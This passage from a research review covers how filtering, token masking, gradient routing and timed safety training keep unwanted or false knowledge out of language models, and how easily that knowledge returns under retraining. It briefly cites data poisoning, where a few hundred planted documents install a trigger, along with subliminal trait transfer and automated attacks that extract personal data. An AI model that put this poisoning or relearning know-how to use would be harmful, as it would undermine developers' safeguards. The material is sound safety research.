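The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in midtraining. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the word search, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. A milder version used the classifier in midtraining only.

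The filtered models scored no better than chance on one test of hazardous knowledge, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no overall loss on benchmarks outside biology. By these measures, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

The two approaches differed much more once the researchers retrained the models on hazardous documents. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

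O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is many, since anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands. They expect a shortage of good data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions, which they used for retraining and testing, cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. When given a summary of a relevant paper, they could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking after filtering largely prevented this and also helped against prompts that contained worked examples. No combination of safeguards withstood retraining combined with an informative prompt.

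The researchers also added false biology to the midtraining data, hoping that wrong knowledge would block correct knowledge better than ignorance did. This brought no clear benefit, and retraining on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models guess by familiarising them with biological language. A language model had also rewritten each document separately, so the falsehoods did not form a coherent story like those Slocum and colleagues used.

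### What carries over to false beliefs

These results apply to false beliefs only by analogy. A filter for hazardous biology can select pages by subject, but true and false pages about the French capital share a subject and much of their vocabulary. To separate them, a filter needs some way to determine which city is correct.

In another respect, errors are an easier case for filtering than dangerous knowledge, because the model can learn the right answer from the text that remains. If only the false pages about France are removed, the model can still learn "Paris" from the true ones. Removing all text on a dangerous virus leaves the model ignorant of it, as intended.

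Resistance to retraining also matters less for errors. It suggests that the weights hold no hidden trace of the knowledge, but it does not protect a model from new falsehoods. Someone could presumably still teach a filtered model a false claim through fine-tuning, as Slocum and colleagues did with ordinary models. A filtered model might also repeat "Berlin" if its prompt included a false page.

Filtering seems to work less well for bad conduct than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which safety-trained models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers if their pretraining data had contained less toxic text. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. A model may also need to have read some toxic text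 to recognise and avoid it.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that removes whole documents can discard a lot of good text to get rid of a few bad phrases. If it keeps those documents, the model may learn from the phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French phrases in English documents. They therefore filter individual tokens.

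Researchers tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving related knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers compared two ways of handling them. With *loss masking*, a marked token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the token in the input with a placeholder.

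Filtering medical tokens out of the training data had a stronger effect than filtering out whole documents. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

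Rathi and Radford then retrained the largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, the one with loss masking needed three times as much, and the one with removal needed 13 times as much. Document filtering therefore had a far smaller advantage than in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. The two teams used different filters, safeguards and measures of recovery, so it is hard to say how large the advantage usually is.

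Token filtering also worked well with later training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering declined both kinds at similar rates. The researchers suggest that a model can easily distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't, and that this is enough for it to decide when to decline.

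Filtering depends on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped more labels at random, even small increases in error made filtering much less effective. Removing more tokens than the classifier recommends can compensate, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

If a page says that the capital of France is Berlin, loss masking could leave "Berlin" out of the training loss and keep the rest of the page. However, the word would still be in the model's input, and the model could learn the error from later words that depend on it, such as a remark that the French parliament overlooks the river Spree. Deleting "Berlin" from the page would also leave that remark in place, so a filter would have to mark every statement that depends on the error.

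### Confining suspect text to one part of the network

Gradient routing is a compromise between filtering and later removal. The model reads all the data, but training directs what it learns from suspect text into a part of the network that developers can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a version with three steps:

1. *Expand.* Add new neurons to some of the network's layers.
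2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in flagged text, reduce or block changes to the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. *Ablate.* Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on acceptable text to repair the damage.

Researchers compared filtering with gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. When they flagged every such story, filtering gave the most lasting removal. When they flagged only some, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as more text was routed.

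Gradient routing can tolerate missed labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If the new neurons have learned from flagged stories to predict words about forests, they will already predict an unflagged forest story fairly well. The loss on that story is therefore smaller, and training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. After training, that number was also closely linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

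Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter successor, selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer block for unwanted knowledge and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | While the model reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unwanted | Whole network active | Reserved part only |
| Confidently labelled as acceptable | Reserved part switched off | Everything else |
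| Unlabelled | Whole network active | All |

The second row teaches the network to work without the reserved part. After training, developers set the reserved weights to zero.

In one test, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter with the same gaps would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The share that leaked into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, although even the largest model tested was tiny.

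A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using the site's own imperfect topic labels. For any given level of general performance, masking removed more biology than filtering did. The researchers then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until each regained the biology performance of an unfiltered model:

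| Method | Retraining steps |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Masking also made the model slightly worse in general, which accounts for part of its resistance. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a filtered model that they had stopped training early to match its general performance, and the two recovered similarly in the later stages. Masking needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

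*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers added a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the labels were complete, deleting the modules gave results close to those of filtering.

With labels for only half of the data, the filtered models predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. The models with deleted modules did as well as an ordinary model does after 60%. That number is high partly because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general knowledge of English. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation between modules.

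With these methods, developers could postpone deciding whether to remove possible errors. They could route text from doubtful sources to one module and delete that module only if the sources proved unreliable, much as SISA could put such sources in a separate shard. None of these studies tested this with false beliefs, and absorption might then cause the model to lose true information too. True pages about the French capital closely resemble the false ones, so some of what the model learns from the true pages could end up in the same module and be deleted with it.

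### Is removal after training too late?

One argument for acting during training is that ordinary training does nothing to keep an ability in one place, so by the end the ability may share weights with many others. Cloud and colleagues point out that finding the relevant part of a finished network is very difficult. An unlearning algorithm can make a small change that causes the model to fail a test, but preventing the ability from returning may require a different and much larger change.

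This argument is strongest for abilities that the training data reinforces constantly. Billions of words of science reinforce a model's knowledge of biology throughout pretraining. A false claim from a few hundred pages gets far less reinforcement, so it may be easier to remove, like the birthdays that Deeb and Roger's model learned late.

The comparisons may also overstate the advantage of prevention, because the unlearning methods they include are not the most durable. Rathi and Radford used RMU, which dates from 2024, as did Shilov and colleagues. Roland and colleagues used a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. None tested the newer, more durable method of Xiao and colleagues.

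### What filters miss and what they cost

A filter can remove only what its developers know to look for. They learn of many errors after release, when users report them, and some statements become false only after training ends. By then, a better filter can help the next model but not the current one.

Training a replacement is expensive, though distillation is sometimes a cheaper substitute. The cost multiplies if developers want several versions. Roland and colleagues needed five training runs to produce five filtered models with different combinations of subjects, whereas one run with removable modules could produce all five.

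Documents that a filter misses matter more for some errors than for others. If someone plants 12,500 documents containing a trigger and a filter catches 98% of them, the remaining 250 would still be enough to make a model respond to the trigger, judging by the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The same filter would probably be adequate for an ordinary false fact, because true pages contradict it.

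Filters that catch nearly everything also discard useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. This filtering did not noticeably hurt performance on general benchmarks. But in the Wikipedia experiment, the filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science damaged the model's knowledge of those subjects. A filter for falsehoods could similarly remove pages that quote a myth to refute it.

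### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Subliminal learning, which Clarke and colleagues used to pass on a habit of answering in German through lists of numbers, poses a different problem for filters because the lesson isn't visible in the text. Researchers first reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

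A filter would find nothing to remove from the lists of numbers, because the trait lies in slight differences in which numbers the teacher model generated. If a harmful tendency can spread in the same way, developers who train on another model's output need to know how that model behaves as well as what its output contains.

But the effect seems fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it mainly in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The *rank* sets how complex the added change can be. A preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at all. The effect weakened or vanished at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

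The effect also depended on the prompt. After one round of training on lists from a teacher that favored wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, up from 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Most of the effect came from changes that acted at the word "Qwen" in the training prompt. The preference was therefore tied to its context, much as misconduct in models trained on insecure code was tied to coding templates.

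These findings make subliminal learning a weaker objection to filtering than it first appeared, especially for pretraining, which normally changes all the weights. But the original researchers also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service changes the weights, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies to those models.

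## Does it matter when the correction comes?

Developers can filter out errors before a model learns them, use unlearning to remove them afterwards, or start correcting the model at any point in between. To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment would give every model the same total training and the same amount of correction. This is hard because a correction that starts earlier usually lasts longer.

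### Unlearning during sleep

The idea of a separate correction phase is decades older than language models. In *The function of dream sleep* (1983), Crick and Mitchison proposed that dreaming weakens unwanted patterns of activity in the brain. They argued that growth and experience leave the brain with "parasitic modes", patterns that random noise sets off too easily. In their account, more or less random signals from the brain stem excite these patterns during sleep, and a process of reverse learning then weakens them.

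In the same issue of *Nature*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, reported a simulation of a similar process, which they had developed independently. Each neuron in their network has a state, μ, of +1 or −1, and Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j. A neuron adds up the signals from all the others and switches to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. The neurons keep updating until nothing changes. To store a memory, the experimenters adjust every connection:

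change in Tᵢⱼ = μᵢ × μⱼ

If the network later starts from part of a stored memory, it usually settles into the whole memory. But some memories attract many more starting states than others, and the network also settles into states that were never stored. Hopfield and colleagues give the example of a network that stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", and then recalls "Walter, grey".

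Their correction phase starts the network in a random state, lets it settle into some final state, f, and slightly weakens that state:

change in Tᵢⱼ = −ε × fᵢ × fⱼ

They then repeat this from new random states. In a test with five memories and 32 neurons, they set ε at 0.01. Before unlearning, the easiest memory to reach attracted about three times as many random starts as the hardest, and unlearning reduced the ratio to 1.4. The network also settled into false memories less often. The states that attract the most random starts get the most unlearning, so the experimenters don't need a list of what is wrong.

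Too much unlearning eventually destroys the real memories. With ε at 0.01, a hundred unlearnings of the same memory cancel the step that stored it. The method also doesn't distinguish true memories from false ones, so if a network recalled "Paris" too readily, unlearning would weaken that memory.

Later researchers have disagreed about what such a phase should target. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* argues that, from a biological point of view, the problem is memories that experience has made too strong, rather than false combinations like "Walter, grey". *Dreaming neural networks* (2018) combines unlearning with reinforcement of the real memories, and the retain set serves the same purpose in newer unlearning methods. Work on these networks continues, for example in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026).

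The simulation shows that the mechanism could work in principle, but not that dreaming works this way. A review of sleep research, *The Ponto-Geniculo-Occipital (PGO) Waves in Dreaming*, says that a growing number of studies support the unlearning theory. Hopfield and colleagues compared the network before and after unlearning, but did not test whether short bursts of unlearning between new memories would work better than one phase at the end.

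### Why order matters in gradient descent

Storing a memory in a Hopfield network changes the connections by an amount that doesn't depend on their current values, so the order of the memories makes no difference. Someone who knew exactly which memory was false could remove it by subtracting that amount. In gradient descent, which the Hopfield network doesn't use, each step depends on the weights left by earlier steps, so the order matters and a false lesson can't be removed by subtracting a fixed amount.

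The toy model of the French capital shows the effect of order. Suppose the model starts with even odds between Paris and Berlin, and trains on ten true and ten false examples at a learning rate of 0.5:

| Order of the same 20 examples | Final probability of Berlin |
|---|---|
| Ten false, then ten true | 26% |
| Alternating, with a false one first | 47% |
| Ten true, then ten false | 74% |

In the toy model, the latest examples have the most influence, which favours a late correction. However, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so each late example changes the weights less. The toy model also has only one adjustable number. In a real network, later layers build on earlier ones, and an error that shapes the early layers could limit what the network can learn afterwards.

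### Early damage that lasts

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found this kind of lasting damage in image classifiers. They based their experiment on children with cataracts, who may never gain normal sight in the affected eye if surgery comes too late. To imitate a cataract, they shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained networks on these blurred images for varying lengths of time, then on sharp images for another 160 epochs.

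Networks that trained on blurred images beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the error rate of a network that had seen only sharp images. Every network finished with the same 160 epochs of sharp images, so too little training on sharp images can't explain the damage.

When the blur lasted only 40 epochs, it did the most harm if it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or no harm if it began much later. The learning rate fell during these runs, which could have made late repairs harder, but the researchers found a similar pattern with a constant rate.

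Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Noise teaches the network nothing about photographs, whereas blurred images teach it that photographs have no fine detail. Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output depended on the weights in each layer. After training on blurred images, the output depended mostly on the last layer. Switching to sharp images early enough made the middle layers more important again, but switching after a long period of blur hardly changed the balance.

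Other early errors left no lasting damage. Networks trained on upside-down images, or with class labels consistently swapped, soon recovered once the researchers fixed the data. Of these errors, swapped labels are the most like a false fact. A network that has learned to call every cat a truck can still recognise cats, and mainly needs to learn the right name. The case for early correction is therefore stronger for errors that affect how a network processes its input than for errors in how it labels that input.

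A later study, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), split each image into two halves and fed them into separate parts of a network. Blurring one half early in training could leave the network relying on the other half even after the blur was gone. Longer blurring did more harm, and deeper networks had more permanent damage.

### Starting from a trained model

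Training in stages can lower accuracy even when all the data is correct. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. They compared these warm starts with networks that trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both kinds of network finished on the same data, and the warm-started ones had more training in total. The table gives results for one network design, an 18-layer ResNet:

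| Dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

Training on the first half of the data for just a few epochs was enough to cause some damage. Certain learning rates and batch sizes eliminated it, but the second round then took about as long as training from scratch, and the final weights bore little relation to those from the first round. A much simpler classifier without hidden layers was hardly affected.

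Ash and Adams noticed that, after a warm start, new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already seen. They evened out the gradients by shrinking the old weights and adding random noise before the second round, much as Lee and colleagues damaged a model before distillation. According to *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), this method did better in tests than retraining from scratch each time new data arrived.

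These experiments show that a later stage can do harm of its own. They contained no deliberate errors, so they don't show how well a later stage would correct one. The harm may be smaller for language models, which developers fine-tune on much less data than they used in pretraining. Ash and Adams say their findings are consistent with earlier evidence that pretraining helps when the later dataset is small.

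### Human preferences during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared early and late correction in a language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers wanted the model to avoid offensive text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke a standard style guide. For each aim, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text.

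The most successful method tested, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on its score. The model still learns to predict the bad text, but it also learns which marker goes with it. When people use the model, they put the "good" marker at the start of the prompt. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering out the worst documents also worked well, but for personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method.

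To test timing, the researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the new method for the rest. All the models trained on about 3.3 billion tokens in total. The table gives the results for personal information, measured as detected items per character:

| When the feedback began | Share of tokens with feedback | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 100% | 0.0013 |
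| Halfway through | 50% | 0.0018 |
| For the last tenth | 10% | 0.0023 |

Early feedback also made the model more resistant to attack. An automated attacker needed ten rounds of improving its prompts to get as much personal information from this model as it got in one round from a model corrected late. But no version was safe, and the attacker was still making progress when the test ended. Early feedback had a clear advantage for offensive text and personal information, but a less clear one for code style.

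The comparison kept total training equal but not the amount of feedback. A model given feedback from the start received ten times as much as one given it only for the last tenth of training. The scores could therefore reflect the amount of feedback rather than its timing, and Korbak and colleagues tie the result to the amount. They also mention that the developers of PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, got good results for toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data. This suggests that developers may not need to mark all the data, but it doesn't show which part they should mark.

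The same method could in principle mark falsehoods, but the scorer would then have to detect that Berlin is the wrong capital, which is harder than detecting an insult or an email address.

### Four starting points for safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested timing in a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens of pretraining. They prepared three kinds of safety material:

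- harmful web pages, rewritten to keep useful information and explain the dangers
- conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request
- harmful text with a warning marker inserted at about 5% of token positions

They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, each model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter.

The best starting point depended on how the models produced their answers. In standard sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. The alternative, SafeBeam, develops ten possible answers side by side and keeps discarding those after which the model most expects the warning marker. The table shows which starting points led to the fewest harmful answers:

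| Test | Standard sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After further training on school mathematics | About 20% | Start |
| Against prompts optimised to break the model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model linking the marker to harmful text, so it makes sense that more practice with the marker usually helped. The researchers suggest that, with standard sampling, a short delay lets the model learn language and general knowledge before it learns about safety.

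The mathematics test is the most relevant to whether a correction lasts, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safe behaviour. This test also showed the clearest differences between starting points. With standard sampling, starting after 60% of pretraining worked well in the first two tests but was not among the best choices in this one. Safety lessons that come late in pretraining may therefore be easier to lose.

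The model that never saw the safety material was the least safe after pretraining. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise and avoid it.

As in the earlier study, total training was equal but the amount of safety material was not. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because more safety material did not consistently make models safer. That pattern could also arise if a moderate amount is better than a large one. Every starting point came with its own amount, so the results can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The safety material may also have been better text in general. On a trivia test, the model that had it from the start scored 12.7%, compared with 5.8% for the one that got it after 60% of training.

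The experiment also differs from a correction because the models had trained on filtered text, not on deliberately harmful lessons, before they trained on the safety material. The results therefore show when to introduce safety lessons, but provide little evidence about how long developers can wait before undoing a bad one.

### Putting the correction next to the mistake

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, put errors and their corrections in the same training text. They trained small models on computer-generated maths problems in which each step depends on earlier results. At the start of a step, they sometimes inserted a quantity that the model could not yet calculate, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

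Learning from these mistakes worked better than learning only from perfect solutions. On problems much longer than those in training, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when each solution step in the training data had a 50% chance of starting with a mistake. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the data with mistakes covered fewer problems. Leaving the wrong steps out of the training loss made little difference.

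The models rarely imitated the errors because the errors varied, so a valid step was usually still the most common choice. As with wrong labels, the models would not have this protection if the errors were consistent.

The researchers next tested whether models could learn to correct mistakes later. They took a model that had trained only on perfect solutions and trained it further on solutions with corrected mistakes, using either LoRA or full training of all the weights. These are the results on the same long problems, with a 20% chance of a mistake at each step:

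| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect solutions only | 78.3% |
| Corrected mistakes from the start | 88.3% |
| Perfect solutions, then LoRA at the lowest rank | 59.4% |
| Perfect solutions, then LoRA at the highest rank | 74.1% |
| Perfect solutions, then full training | 88.6% |

LoRA did somewhat better when the loss left out the wrong steps, but it still brought little improvement. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend putting mistakes and corrections into pretraining, and they strongly discourage leaving them to fine-tuning.

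The last row suggests a narrower conclusion, that the late stage failed when it could change only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights at the same late point worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining, which doubled the total. The researchers also trained a model on corrected mistakes from the start, using the same doubled total, and the two-stage model did no better.

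Adding error detection was much easier than adding error correction. With very little extra training, a detector could determine with 99% accuracy, from the model's internal activity, whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. But when the researchers used this detector to make the model go back and try again, accuracy on a similar set of long problems rose only from 78% to about 80%. The model often failed to find the right step even when a wrong one had been detected.

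Real texts rarely contain a mistake followed at once by its correction, since writers usually delete their errors. Ye and colleagues therefore tried an easier substitute, copying a later step of a correct solution to an earlier position and marking it as a mistake. With a 10% chance of this at each step, accuracy on the long problems was 88.3%. At 50% it fell to 54.7%, well below the accuracy from training on perfect solutions alone. This method marks some valid steps as mistakes, which may be why using it so often lowered accuracy so much.

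This work teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes while answering, which is different from removing a false belief. A related approach to false facts, which none of these experiments tested, would be to train on pages that state the myth about Berlin and immediately refute it.

### Separating timing from quantity

These studies give language model developers more reason to start correction early than to wait until the end, but they don't show that early correction works better than the same amount of late correction. A fairer test could adapt the experiment on personal information by training three models on the same text with the same amount of feedback. One model would get feedback on the first half of the text, another on the last half, and the third on every second document.

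Based on the toy model, the model with late feedback would look best when training ended, but only because its correction was the most recent. So the researchers would need to train all three models further on ordinary text and test them again. If the late correction faded faster than the other two, developers would have a reason to correct early or throughout training, even without using more feedback.
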